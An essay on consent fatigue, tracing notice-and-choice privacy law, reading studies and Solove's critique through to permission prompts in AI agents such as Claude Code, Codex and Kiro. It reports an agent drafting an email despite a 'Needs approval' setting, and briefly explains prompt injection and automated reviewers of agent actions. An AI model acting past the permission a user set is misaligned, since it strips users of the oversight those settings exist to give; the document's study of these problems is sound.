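# Consent fatigue, the failure of notice-and-choice, and AI agents that ask for permission

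## Notice-and-choice, and how AI agents ask for permission

Consent fatigue is the tendency of people to think less about each request for consent as requests accumulate. Privacy lawyers use the term mostly about websites, which ask visitors to accept privacy policies and tracking. The makers of AI agents (language models with tools that let them run commands, send messages or spend money) now describe a similar problem in their own products. OpenAI uses the term "approval fatigue" in *Sandbox*, its guide to the restricted environment in which its coding agent, Codex, works.

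Suppose a man joins a photo-sharing service. Small print under the "Create account" button links to the terms and the privacy policy, with the words "by continuing you agree". He presses the button without opening either link, and the company treats him as having agreed to everything in both documents, which may include the sale of his data to advertisers.

A programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent stops for approval before running the tests, again before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, used to face this sequence, and that each prompt made sense on its own. The agent's twentieth request of the morning is for a command that deletes and recreates a build folder. It looks much like the other nineteen, and the programmer presses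 "Allow".

In both cases a small act changes what someone else may do. Consent here means an act by which a person makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong or unlawful. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this "moral magic", a phrase that Daniel Solove takes up in *Murky Consent* (2024), along with her example that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". Similarly, the owner's consent turns deleting a folder on their computer from vandalism into maintenance. Because consent can change so much, philosophers usually require that the person act voluntarily, know what they are agreeing to, and be competent to decide, and a click alone is poor evidence of any of these.

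### Notice-and-choice and express consent

American privacy law relies mostly on notice-and-choice, the rule that a posted notice plus a failure to object or leave counts as consent. It began as a business habit in the late 1990s, when websites started to post statements of what they did with visitors' data, and visitors who disliked the terms could go elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, endorsed the practice in a report to Congress, *Privacy Online* (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998). The report said that a site could give notice "easily" by posting a disclosure, and that a user could exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen".

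Landesberg and colleagues were less complacent than those phrases suggest. FTC staff had examined 1,402 commercial websites that March. More than 85% collected personal information, but in the random sample of commercial sites only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. One medical clinic's referral service asked people for their name, address, insurer and medical problems without saying who would see the answers. Landesberg and colleagues wanted notices to be "unavoidable and understandable", a standard that a grey link at the foot of a page does not meet. Notice and choice were also only two of their five principles; the others were access to one's own data, security, and enforcement.

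An opt-in rule bars a company from using a person's data until the person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows the use until the person objects. The difference matters because most people do nothing most of the time, which keeps their data off limits under opt-in and available under opt-out. None of the nine industry guidelines submitted to the FTC for the report proposed opt-in for adults.

The FTC enforced privacy notices through its existing power to act against deceptive trade practices, which it interpreted to cover broken promises in the notices. Solove credits this enforcement with giving the notices what force they had, since few customers sued over them and most of those suits faltered. But each company wrote its own promises, so a company that disclosed the sale of data in its notice could sell the data without breaking a promise.

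By 2000 the FTC had concluded that fair practice online needed legislation. The American laws that Solove describes mostly rely on notice and choice. A 1999 statute requires banks and other financial institutions to give customers a privacy notice and a right to opt out of some data sharing. By 2023 about a dozen states had passed consumer privacy laws, all built mainly on a posted notice and a right to opt out, although few people read such notices.

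The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) instead allows an organisation to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, which include consent, performing a contract and pursuing the organisation's legitimate interests. Consent must be express, meaning that the person gives it by a positive act such as ticking a box or clicking "accept".

The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, sets out four conditions in *Consent under GDPR* (2026), and consent that fails any one of them is invalid:

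- It must be freely given. A photo-editing app may not refuse to edit photographs because the user declines location tracking and targeted advertising, neither of which editing requires.
- It must be specific, with a separate request for each purpose.
- It must be informed, so the person learns beforehand who will process which data, and why.
- It must be unambiguous. Silence, a pre-ticked box or scrolling down a page does not count.

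People may also withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it.

Under these rules, the man at the sign-up page has not agreed to advertising. To rely on his consent for that, the company would have to ask him separately and accept a refusal. This is an improvement, but asking separately for each purpose means more requests. The drafters of the GDPR seem to have foreseen this, because Recital 32, part of the regulation's preamble (reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*), requires electronic requests to be "not unnecessarily disruptive" to the service. People still grew tired of the requests, a problem Solove calls consent fatigue.

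### From proposed action to prompt

A language model on its own produces only text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a system that combines such a model with non-AI software that can call and run external tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and gives the details, for example the command-line tool and the command to run. The call has no effect until the software reads it and carries it out. The software then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next call, and the cycle repeats until the task ends.

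Before running a call the model proposes, the surrounding software checks it against its settings and then runs it, refuses it, or stops and shows it to the user. In the last case the user sees a permission prompt, a request to allow or deny one action while the agent works. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts "runtime permission requests." If the user allows the action, the software runs it; otherwise the model receives the refusal as it would any other result and may propose another approach.

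Products differ in which agent actions need the user's approval. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system of agents for scientific computing in which the agent can read logs and documentation and edit files inside the user's project without asking. The system asks before the agent writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because the agent's configuration is stored there and an unapproved change to it could alter what the agent needs permission for. Submitting a computing job always requires approval, even from users who have switched off confirmation for routine commands.

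OpenAI's Codex runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can affect. In the usual configuration, Codex reads, edits and runs routine commands inside the project folder and asks for permission only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Figures for Kiro give some idea of how often an agent asks. Giri and Raina report that it asked before 15.8% of tool calls over one week of command-line sessions.

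The answers that a permission request offers also matter. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes one version of the company's browser agent in which the user can choose "Allow this time only", "Deny" or "Allow all for this website". The last option is a standing rule that approves future actions on that site, but it appears in the same place and takes the same click as permission for a single step. Anthropic limits the risk by still requiring approval for downloading files, entering sensitive information and granting authorisations.

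### Why developers chose to ask

An agent has reason to ask for permission because it lacks some of the information it needs to decide alone. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users cannot list in advance every permission a task will need, since new sub-goals appear as the work proceeds. Fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden commands, do not supply the missing information. For example, whether an agent can safely delete all temporary files in a project folder depends on how the user works and what they keep there. A more capable model would not entirely solve the problem, because only the user knows some of this information.

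There is also a security argument for asking the user. Agents read web pages, emails and files, and an attacker can plant text in them that the model mistakes for instructions, which is called prompt injection. A second model that checks the first may fall for the same text. Users can be deceived too, but if they make the final decision, an attacker has to deceive both the person and the model.

Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found prompts of this kind in 15. They read the convergence as large-scale validation of keeping humans involved, which seems too generous. Prompts are easy to build and to defend afterwards, so their popularity with developers is weak evidence that they protect anyone. Wang and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a single request to restructure a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts and turn users into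 "OK-button machines".

### Five commercial agents in mid-2026

Michael and Roesner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, give the most careful account of what users then encountered. In late May and early June 2026 they tested five products: Anthropic's Claude chatbot and its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex, ChatGPT in its ordinary chat mode, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser. For each product they started with a clean installation and an account made for the test, and looked for permission settings. Where they could, they granted limited access, such as to a test Gmail account or one folder. They then set tasks that the access should cover, repeated them under each available setting, revoked the access, and checked whether the agent had lost it.

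Four of the five products asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode was the strictest. It required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance. Agent mode, from the same company, offered no permissions for its remote browser and opened Gmail without asking.

Claude's chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each tool. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, but the browser's log also showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported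 it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but the lack of a reliable setting is more serious, because users who wanted to be asked every time could only be sure of preventing unapproved actions by disconnecting the tool.

Once a Claude Cowork session had permission to read or delete files in a folder, the user could not withdraw it within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones stayed in the history and kept it. Cowork would fail the GDPR's rule on withdrawing consent, although that rule concerns personal data and does not govern folder access as such.

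Codex made it clearer who decided whether an action could proceed. Users could turn on an automated review, in which a model made that decision for them. The review was off by default and users could disable it at any time, but it applied to every tool in the session or to none. Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tended towards extremes, either prompting users often or relying on a reviewer that users could barely see or control. They could observe these closed-source products only from outside, and the products were changing quickly.

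The largest change since then is at Anthropic. In March 2026 its coding agent, Claude Code, still asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. From 14 August, new sessions on most subscription plans began in "auto mode", a form of automated review. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that users were approving 97% of prompts. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. Users can still choose a manual mode, which stops before most edits, commands and network access, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Claude Code also resumes prompting automatically when the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

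Kiro gained a comparable option in November. OpenAI has not gone as far. Its permissions guide for the ChatGPT desktop app and Codex, *权限* ("Permissions"), recommends "Ask for approval" for most tasks, and users must enable automated review in the desktop app's settings before they can select it. In April, Wang and colleagues found no production system that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Claude's new default comes close to that, but uses the user as a fallback.

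Users of all these products still give permission through prompts, some many times an hour and others only when the software cannot settle a case. A prompt is much better in form than a notice because it arrives before the action, concerns one command, and waits for a positive answer. The consent it obtains therefore looks specific and unambiguous in the GDPR's sense, but it may not be informed. Salerno and colleagues point out that a developer has to judge both what an operation will do and whether it belongs to the task they delegated, and the programmer with twenty requests before eleven has to make both judgments twenty times. Prompts fix notice-and-choice if it failed because silence counted as agreement, but not if it failed because people faced more requests than they could understand and weigh, since an agent produces requests far faster than any website did.

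## Whether people read and understand notices and terms

A notice can guide a decision only if the person opens it, understands it and acts on it. Each step can fail separately, so a bigger link does not help a reader who cannot understand the text it leads to. Most of the evidence concerns websites and software licences, which researchers were studying long before people used AI agents.

### Opening the document

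The most reliable figures on how often people open terms come from real shopping sessions. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. One or two in every thousand shoppers opened the end-user licence agreement, the contract that governs use of the program, and most of them read only a small part of it.

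That count was generous. In an earlier draft with a slightly smaller sample, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) included anyone who kept the licence open for at least one second. Shoppers were somewhat more likely to look when the seller was small or the product was freeware, which buyers have some reason to distrust. People may sensibly have been saving their attention for riskier cases, but very few looked even then.

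*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) tested what people do with privacy policies and terms of service when they sign up for a service. The researchers asked 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% took the "quick join" option, which accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes about half an hour to read. Nobody could skip the terms of service, yet the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them and 93% accepted. Those terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. The researchers counted 98% of the students as having missed these clauses.

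Older adults behaved much like the students. *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a similar test on 500 Americans aged 50 to 86, in which 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Of the 112 who opened it, half left within about 24 seconds, though the text would take at least 26 minutes to read. NameDrop's terms now required users to give up a kidney instead of a child, and 83.4% accepted them.

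The use of an invented service is a bigger worry than the use of students. Participants thought they were evaluating a site before its launch and were told they could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little to lose by agreeing. Some may have seen the kidney clause and taken it for a joke. In the study of older adults, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch inferred who had noticed the clause from an open question about concerns, and only four people mentioned it. But 83 people rejected the terms, so not mentioning the clause is weak evidence of having missed it. The reading times are stronger evidence that people didn't read the terms, because half of the participants spent 32 seconds or less on 4,741 words, which is too little time for anyone to read them.

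Watching people is a more reliable way to learn whether they read policies than asking them. In one study, just under half of the older adults said they often or sometimes accept policies without reading them, although more than three quarters had just done so. In a companion survey, they reported spending over 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they signed up.

Showing the text of a policy by default helps a little. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of the participants who had only a link to a policy ticked the box without following it. Participants who were shown the 451-word policy looked at it for nearly a minute, about half the time needed to read it properly.

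People who open a long document still have to find the part that matters to them. *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier* (2026) points out that readers choose sections by their headings, so a clear disclosure can fail if it appears in a section they skip. Someone in Ohio has no obvious reason to read a section headed "Your California Privacy Rights", even if it contains the policy's plainest account of what data the company sells.

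### How long reading would take

Few people would have time to read all the notices that notice-and-choice assumes they read. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated how long an American internet user would need to read the privacy policy of every site they visited, once a year. They multiplied the minutes per policy by the number of different sites.

For the minutes, they measured the policies of 75 popular websites. The median was 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes at 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high school education. For the sites, they started from monthly figures by the audience-measurement company Nielsen and reduced them to allow for sites that people return to:

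| | At work | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Different sites per month | 59 | 112 |
| Times 12 months | 708 | 1,344 |
| Share counted after allowing for return visits | 66% | 74% |
| Different sites per year | 467 | 995 |

That makes 1,462 sites a year. At ten minutes each, reading their policies takes 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours, which is 40 minutes a day. The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which these inputs do not produce. Lower and higher inputs gave a range of 181 to 304 hours. McDonald and Cranor also timed people who skimmed a policy for one basic fact, which took 6.3 minutes per policy, or 154 hours a year.

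The estimate is rough. To allow for return visits, McDonald and Cranor extrapolated from weekly figures to a whole year, and they acknowledge that the extrapolation may not hold over that long. They also assumed that every site's policy was as long as those of popular sites, but most are shorter. *Privacy Policies over Time* (2020), an analysis of about a million policies, puts the median in 2009 at 876 words. If all 1,462 policies had been that long, reading them would have taken about 85 hours. This is probably too low, because a minority of very long policies raises the average above the median, but it is still two working weeks a year.

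Policies have grown since then. The median in *Privacy Policies over Time* reached 1,522 words in 2019, and among the thousand most popular sites it was already 3,303 in 2018. With that second figure and the same number of sites, McDonald and Cranor's calculation gives about 322 hours of reading a year. The GDPR, which was meant to inform people, contributed to the growth. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (2018) compares 6,278 English-language policies before and after the regulation, and finds that European ones became 35% longer on average and those worldwide 25% longer.

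AI companies' policies are long too. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, collected 74 versions of the privacy policies of model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They averaged 3,346 words, about 54% more than the average for websites in 2019. That comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because well-known companies have long had longer policies. *Privacy Policies Across the Ages* (2022) gives an average of 3,200 words in 2018 for a collection drawn almost entirely from higher-ranked sites. The difference in reading difficulty is more striking. By 2025 the median AI policy required almost 16 years of schooling, against about 13 for websites in 2019, and three quarters of the sentences contained a vague word such as "might" or "sometimes".

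Nobody needs to read every policy, and people can reasonably ignore most policies from sites to which they give no sensitive information. But they have to read a little to know which ones to ignore. Solove argues that even people with time to read every policy could not manage their privacy this way.

### Understanding the terms

Some researchers have tested whether people understand a policy when it is put in front of them. In *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave each of 749 internet users a policy from one of six companies, either in its original prose or in a standardised format. Participants could consult the policy while they answered questions about it. About 91% could tell whether the site used cookies (small files that let it recognise a returning visitor), which they could find by searching for the word. Accuracy fell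 when they had to interpret the text. Around 60% understood whether the company would share their email address, and 46% answered correctly about telemarketing, where guessing among the three possible answers would have scored 33%.

The format of a policy affected how accurately readers answered some questions. One company's original policy was 13 printed pages long, and the single link for leaving its marketing list was halfway through a paragraph. Only a third of its readers answered correctly about opting out, compared with 85% of those given a standardised bulleted report. "Layered" notices, which put a short summary before the full text, made readers faster but less accurate, apparently because few read past the summary.

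Recent experiments have had similar results. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 293 parents decided whether a young child could use a learning app. All of them had to scroll to the end of the privacy policy and then take a six-question quiz, with five correct answers counted as adequate understanding. The researchers tested six designs, with additions such as highlighting, plain-language explanations and enforced pauses. The best design followed the policy with a timed slide show of its key terms. With that design, 41.7% of parents passed at the first attempt, which was not a statistically significant improvement on plain text.

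Parents in three of the designs could retake the quiz if they failed, and 66.4% of those who did so improved their score. So people can learn more from a policy if someone makes them go back to it. But these parents knew which questions they had got wrong, and some of the improvement may have come from searching the policy for those answers.

How well people understand a policy seems to depend most on whether they pay attention. Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, tracked the eye movements of 48 people, mainly students, as they read a 2,000-word policy in one of three layouts. The layout changed where they looked but did not significantly change how much they understood. Those who looked longer understood more, whatever the layout, although the correlation was moderate. Participants in all three groups rated their own carefulness at about five out of ten, even though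 the eye tracker recorded large differences in how they read.

Plainly worded statements can still be hard to understand. In *Signed, Sealed,... Confused* (2025), participants rated how well they understood short statements of what a service's terms allow. On average, they gave a no-refund rule 9.67 and a statement that the service claims to comply with the GDPR 2.67. The GDPR statement is just as short, but it is hard to understand without knowing what the GDPR requires.

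Many people lack that background. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) tested what Americans know about digital marketing and the rules that govern it. The University of Pennsylvania describes the sample as nationally representative, with more than 2,000 people. More than eight in ten wrongly believed that the federal health privacy law stops apps from selling users' health data to marketers, according to Malwarebytes' *Consent to gather data is a “misguided” solution, study reveals* (2023). Only about one in three knew that an online store may legally charge customers different prices depending on where they are. Still, 80% believed that what companies know about them can harm them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don’t Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*.

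The title of the Turow survey is stronger than its questions can support, because someone who starts out ignorant could still learn what they need from a good notice. But people who skip the notice have to rely on assumptions, and the survey shows that many people assume legal protections that do not exist.

People can also assume they have given permissions they have not. The University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate* describes an experiment in which Kugler and Strahilevitz showed 1,441 Americans extracts from the policies of Facebook and Google. Some read an old, vague version, and others read a newer one that explicitly explained the company's facial recognition or automated email analysis. The wording made no measurable difference. Participants thought they had authorised practices they considered highly intrusive, even after reading language that lawyers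 and a judge had found insufficient. Unlike a lawyer, who would judge the text, they seemed to rely on their experience of what companies usually get away with.

Trained readers do better than ordinary customers, but they still differ on what terms say. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) analysed the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Two researchers read each service's terms independently, with a list of 59 questions and examples of the language to look for. In 86 cases, roughly a quarter of all the answers, the two readers gave different answers or one reported something the other had not. A colleague experienced with legal terms then went through the documents with each pair to settle the correct reading. Ordinary customers read the terms without a question list, a second reader or an expert to resolve doubts.

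All six services disclaimed any assurance of quality, even to paying customers, and reserved the right to change the service without notice. The terms also made users responsible for keeping the model's output within the provider's rules, although users don't control the model or know how it works.

The best evidence that better design can help is the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), which reports six online experiments that the team ran for the UK government with 7,953 participants. In one, people saw a checkout page for a T-shirt and answered eight questions about the terms. They averaged 3.4 correct answers when the terms were behind a link, and about 4.6 when the page included a summary of four key terms, either illustrated with icons or written as questions and answers. Most of the gain was on the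 four terms in the summary, and scores on the other terms did not fall. Putting the full terms in a scrolling box also raised scores, but by less.

In another experiment, a "5 min read" label doubled the share of people who opened a privacy policy, from 16% to 33%. The Behavioural Insights Team did not know whether a longer estimate would put people off, and the average AI company's policy takes 13 minutes to read. In a third experiment, on a price comparison site, explanations that appeared as people filled in each field raised comprehension by 8.9%, while a layered summary did not help.

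These large, well-designed trials show that presentation can matter. But the researchers told participants in advance that they would have to answer questions, and paid them about ten pence for each correct answer, a reward shoppers don't get. Each participant also saw only two documents, too few for repetition to wear down their attention. The gains are best read as evidence of what design can do for people who already have a reason to read.

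### Acting on what they learn

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested people who had no such reason. They had a market research firm run what looked like an ordinary survey on risky sexual behaviour, and varied the privacy notice at the start. The notices described alarming practices, including selling the answers and giving them to insurance companies. Some versions followed the recommended practices for clear writing and layout, and the researchers also tested warning boxes that highlighted the least expected terms. A control group saw a blank screen.

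Simplifying the privacy policy had little or no effect on what people understood or on how much they disclosed about their sex lives. "People were very pleased with our policy," Chilton told a conference, according to the University of Chicago Law School, and those who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too. Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that disclosures like privacy policies are useless, so he and Chilton circulated a draft of the paper before they collected the data, which gives less reason to suspect that they shaped the analysis to fit his view. Still, respondents had come to answer a survey and may have trusted researchers more than they would trust a shop.

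The evidence from real purchases is similar. Mandatory disclosure has to get more people to read the terms, and what they read has to affect what they buy. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) examined both conditions using browsing data on software shoppers. Making the licence more prominent did little to increase readership, and those who did read it were equally likely to buy whether the terms were balanced or heavily favoured the seller.

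Ma and colleagues found the same gap between knowledge and action. Three of their designs let parents consent regardless of their quiz score, and 97.3% of those who failed the quiz consented. In the plain-text version, parents saw which answers they had got wrong before they decided. No real child's data was at risk, so parents may have been less cautious than usual. But a quiz also makes people much more aware of what they don't know than any real sign-up page does.

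Some evidence suggests that reading changes decisions. In the student study, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found that those who declined the privacy policy had spent 30 seconds longer on it than those who accepted. Those who declined the terms of service had spent 90 seconds longer, a large difference given that the average was 51 seconds. Perhaps these students read far enough to find something objectionable, but they may equally have read longer because they were already suspicious. The groups were also small, since only 3% declined the policy and 7% the terms, and Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch found no significant difference in reading time between the older adults who accepted and those who refused.

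In one of the British experiments, the icon summary on the price comparison site raised comprehension but lowered people's trust in the company and their interest in its product. The Behavioural Insights Team thought the summary might have made it clearer to readers that the company could make money from their data. If so, disclosure worked as it is supposed to, by giving people information that changed their view of the company. The drop in trust and interest also gives companies a reason to avoid clearer notices. However, the T-shirt summaries did not reduce trust or interest, and the researchers warn that secondary results like these should be treated with caution.

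Users of AI services seldom use the data choices they are offered either. Tao and colleagues cite a survey of 211 users of conversational AI in which only 7% had opted out of having their data used to train models. Some of the others may have been happy to contribute, but many misunderstood what opting out involved, so the 93% cannot all be said to have given informed consent.

### Whether a few readers can protect everyone

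Economists answer much of this by arguing that most people do not need to read the terms. A seller usually offers the same terms to everyone and cannot tell careful customers from careless ones. If enough careful customers would walk away from bad terms, the seller does better by offering good terms to everyone, including customers who never read them. Schwartz and Wilde set out this "informed minority" argument in 1979, and it has influenced courts as well as scholars. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American appeals court enforced a software licence that the buyer could read only after opening the box, partly on the ground that competition among sellers protects consumers.

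The argument is sound, but it applies only when enough customers read the terms. Suppose that a seller makes a profit of *m* on each sale, that a fairer term would cost it *c* per customer, and that a share *r* of customers read the terms and would leave over the unfair version. If the price stays the same, the fairer term pays only when *r* × *m* is greater than *c*. If one customer in three would read and leave, and the profit is $60, the seller would spend up to $20 per customer on the fairer term. If only two in a thousand would, it would spend up to 12 cents.

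Schwartz and Wilde used a numerical example in which a third of buyers were informed about prices. In the browsing data, the share of shoppers who opened a licence was more than 150 times smaller than that. Bakos and colleagues also estimated what it would cost software companies to offer maintenance and support, a term that buyers would like. They estimated that sellers would lose less money by letting every informed customer go than by offering it. They thought this would probably hold even if 10 to 100 times as many people read the licences.

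Even that calculation assumes that readers leave when they dislike the terms, and Marotta-Wurgler found no sign that they do. Even if more people opened the document, the argument would still depend on a minority who are both informed and willing to shop elsewhere, and many services have no obviously better alternative. Pandit and colleagues found the same disclaimers of quality in the terms of all six AI services.

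The click data do not prove that terms are bad. Bakos and colleagues note that sellers may behave decently for other reasons, above all their reputation. Journalists, regulators and campaigners also read terms on other people's behalf, and customers who would never open a licence still hear about scandals. But concern for reputation restrains sellers most when customers can notice the fault. A buyer knows when a program crashes and the company refuses to help, but someone whose data a company has sold to an insurer may never connect the sale with a higher premium.

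For people who read a document to protect those who don't, everyone must also get the same document. A company gives all its users the same terms, so a single lawyer or journalist can examine them for millions of people. An AI agent's request to delete a particular folder appears once, to one user, and nobody else will read it.

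## Solove's critique and how far it applies to AI agents

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that consent would fail even if people read and understood every privacy notice, because they still could not judge what most requests for data would lead to. Clearer notices and more careful reading would fix much of what goes wrong with privacy policies, but not this problem. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012) is his main statement of the argument. It appeared in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2013 and in Spanish as *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento* (2013). In it he criticizes privacy self-management, his name for leaving each person to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of every use of their data.

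The approach goes back to 1973, when a US government report proposed a set of Fair Information Practices for computerised records. These included telling people about the records kept on them and giving them a say before their data was put to a new use. Solove observes that hardly any version of these principles specifies which data an organisation may collect or what it may do with them, so nearly any use is allowed if the person is notified and agrees. Reformers tend to keep this structure. In 2012 the FTC and the White House were both dissatisfied with existing practice, but the new privacy frameworks they published still centred on giving people better choices.

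### Problems of judgement

Solove begins with cognitive problems, some of them familiar from the studies of privacy policies. Most people skip the text, misunderstand it or assume protections that do not exist. He adds that those who do understand it usually lack the expertise to judge the consequences.

A shorter notice is easier to read but gives the reader less information to base a decision on. The consequences of handing over data can be complicated, and a notice short enough for most people to read has to leave most of them out. So Solove doubts that better drafting can help much.

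Even a well-informed choice can go wrong, because people judge risk poorly. They rate familiar dangers as more serious than unfamiliar ones, and their answers change with how a choice is presented. Solove also cites research by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein that found people take more risks when they feel in control, whether or not they are. This is a problem for AI agents, because a "Deny" button makes users feel in control even when they can't tell what they would be denying.

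### Problems that a perfect reader would still have

Solove thinks that even someone with none of these weaknesses could not manage their privacy effectively, because of structural problems in how the decisions reach them. He makes the same claim in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) about people who are rational and have not been manipulated.

One structural problem is scale. Solove compares people managing their privacy to a student whose teachers each set some reading for the same evening. Each assignment is reasonable, but five or six together are too much. Many of the organisations that hold people's data also never deal with them directly, and people can't manage their privacy with a company they have never heard of.

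In a comment on Schneier on Security's *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (2013), Patrick Cahalan described paying a mobile phone company a $200 deposit to avoid giving it a social security number. Four years later, after the company had merged with another, its website prompted him for the last four digits of the number, and they worked. The company had obtained the number from someone else despite his effort to withhold it.

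The legal scholar Corren calls the work that falls on individuals the "consent burden". She wants regulators to consider it when they write rules, as they routinely consider the burden of regulation on firms.

Another structural problem is aggregation, in which a company infers a harmful fact from harmless ones that a person revealed at different times. Solove imagines someone who has given out 50,000 pieces of data over a decade without harm. The next piece is just as innocuous, but a new algorithm combines it with some of the old ones and reveals something damaging. Given what the person knew at the time, none of the 50,001 disclosures was a mistake. Something similar happened when AOL released supposedly anonymous search records and a reporter identified one of the users from her searches.

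The remaining structural problem Solove describes is the difficulty of assessing harm. Companies usually ask for consent when they collect data, when the benefit is immediate but the harmful use may be years away. Most of the harms are also small and scattered. Solove compares them to bee stings, since one hardly matters but a thousand can kill. Some of the harm also falls on society. Solove and the scholars he cites argue that privacy supports free inquiry and self-government, which few people consider when signing up for an app.

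These arguments are strongest against the idea that people can manage all their data, and weaker against the idea that they can manage some of it. A woman who wants to keep a pregnancy from her employer can act sensibly on partial knowledge. Solove accepts that people can manage their privacy selectively, and notes that some take great care over who sees their social media profiles. Uncertainty alone does not make a choice pointless either, because people take jobs and sign mortgages without knowing how they will turn out. But they usually find out whether a job was a bad choice. Someone who pays more for insurance because of a shopping record may never learn why, and so cannot choose better next time.

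### The consent dilemma

If people can't judge these requests, the law could decide for them which uses of data to allow. Solove is wary of this too. Consent to the use of data is often not meaningful, but rules that override it deny people a choice even more directly. He calls this problem the consent dilemma.

Solove's main example is a woman with bulimia who wants to write publicly about her illness. An employer might read her writing and refuse to hire her. But she finds it cathartic, and it may help other people and could start a career for her. A law that stopped her in order to protect her freedom would restrict it. Other people like targeted advertising and want companies to track them. Solove also points out that the law lets people smoke, play football and work in coal mines, which can seriously harm them. Overriding consent is easier to justify when the consequences are plainly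 bad, but the consequences of collecting data usually depend on how people later use the data.

Requiring people to opt in does not resolve the dilemma. Solove was once optimistic about opt-in rules but came to think they would fail, because companies can make agreement a condition of service, as Apple did with an iTunes agreement that often ran to more than fifty screens on an iPhone. Companies may also word each request more broadly to avoid asking again, and feel entitled to do more with the data once they have an explicit yes. Developers of AI agents have a similar reason to ask broadly, because a user who clicks "Allow all for this website" spares both sides many later requests.

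In his summary of the article, Solove argues that lawmakers should develop a coherent approach to consent that reflects how people actually decide, and accept that people can manage their privacy only selectively. He also wants lawmakers to pay more attention to later uses of data and write more rules about what companies may do. His later proposal of "murky consent" goes further and would give most privacy consent little legal weight.

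The dilemma extends well beyond privacy. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026) describes growing reliance on consent throughout American law, along with growing doubts about whether consent can serve its legal purposes. Developers of agents face a small version of the same dilemma. Barring agents from bank accounts would protect users who approve requests without thinking, but it would also stop a man with failing eyesight from having an agent pay his bills.

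### Ten requests for one trip

Solove wrote about organisations that collect data, but the structural problems he identified also arise when one agent carries out one task. Suppose a woman asks an agent to plan and book a four-day trip to Lisbon for a friend's wedding, and the agent asks her permission ten times while doing it.

| | Request | Reason | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read her calendar | Find travel dates | When she is away from home |
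| 2 | Search her email for the invitation | Find the venue and times | Messages from friends and family |
| 3 | Use her phone's location | Choose an airport | Her home address |
| 4 | View her bank account | Set a budget | Her balance, salary and debts |
| 5 | Read her past bookings | Match her preferences | Where she has stayed, and with whom |
| 6 | Open a scan of her passport | Fill in the airline's form | Her passport number and date of birth |
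| 7 | Visit hotel websites | Compare rooms | Nothing, though the pages may contain planted instructions |
| 8 | Pay with a saved card | Book the flight | Her card details |
| 9 | Message her neighbour | Arrange for someone to feed the cat | Where she keeps the spare key |
| 10 | Email the hotel | Ask about late check-in | Her arrival time |

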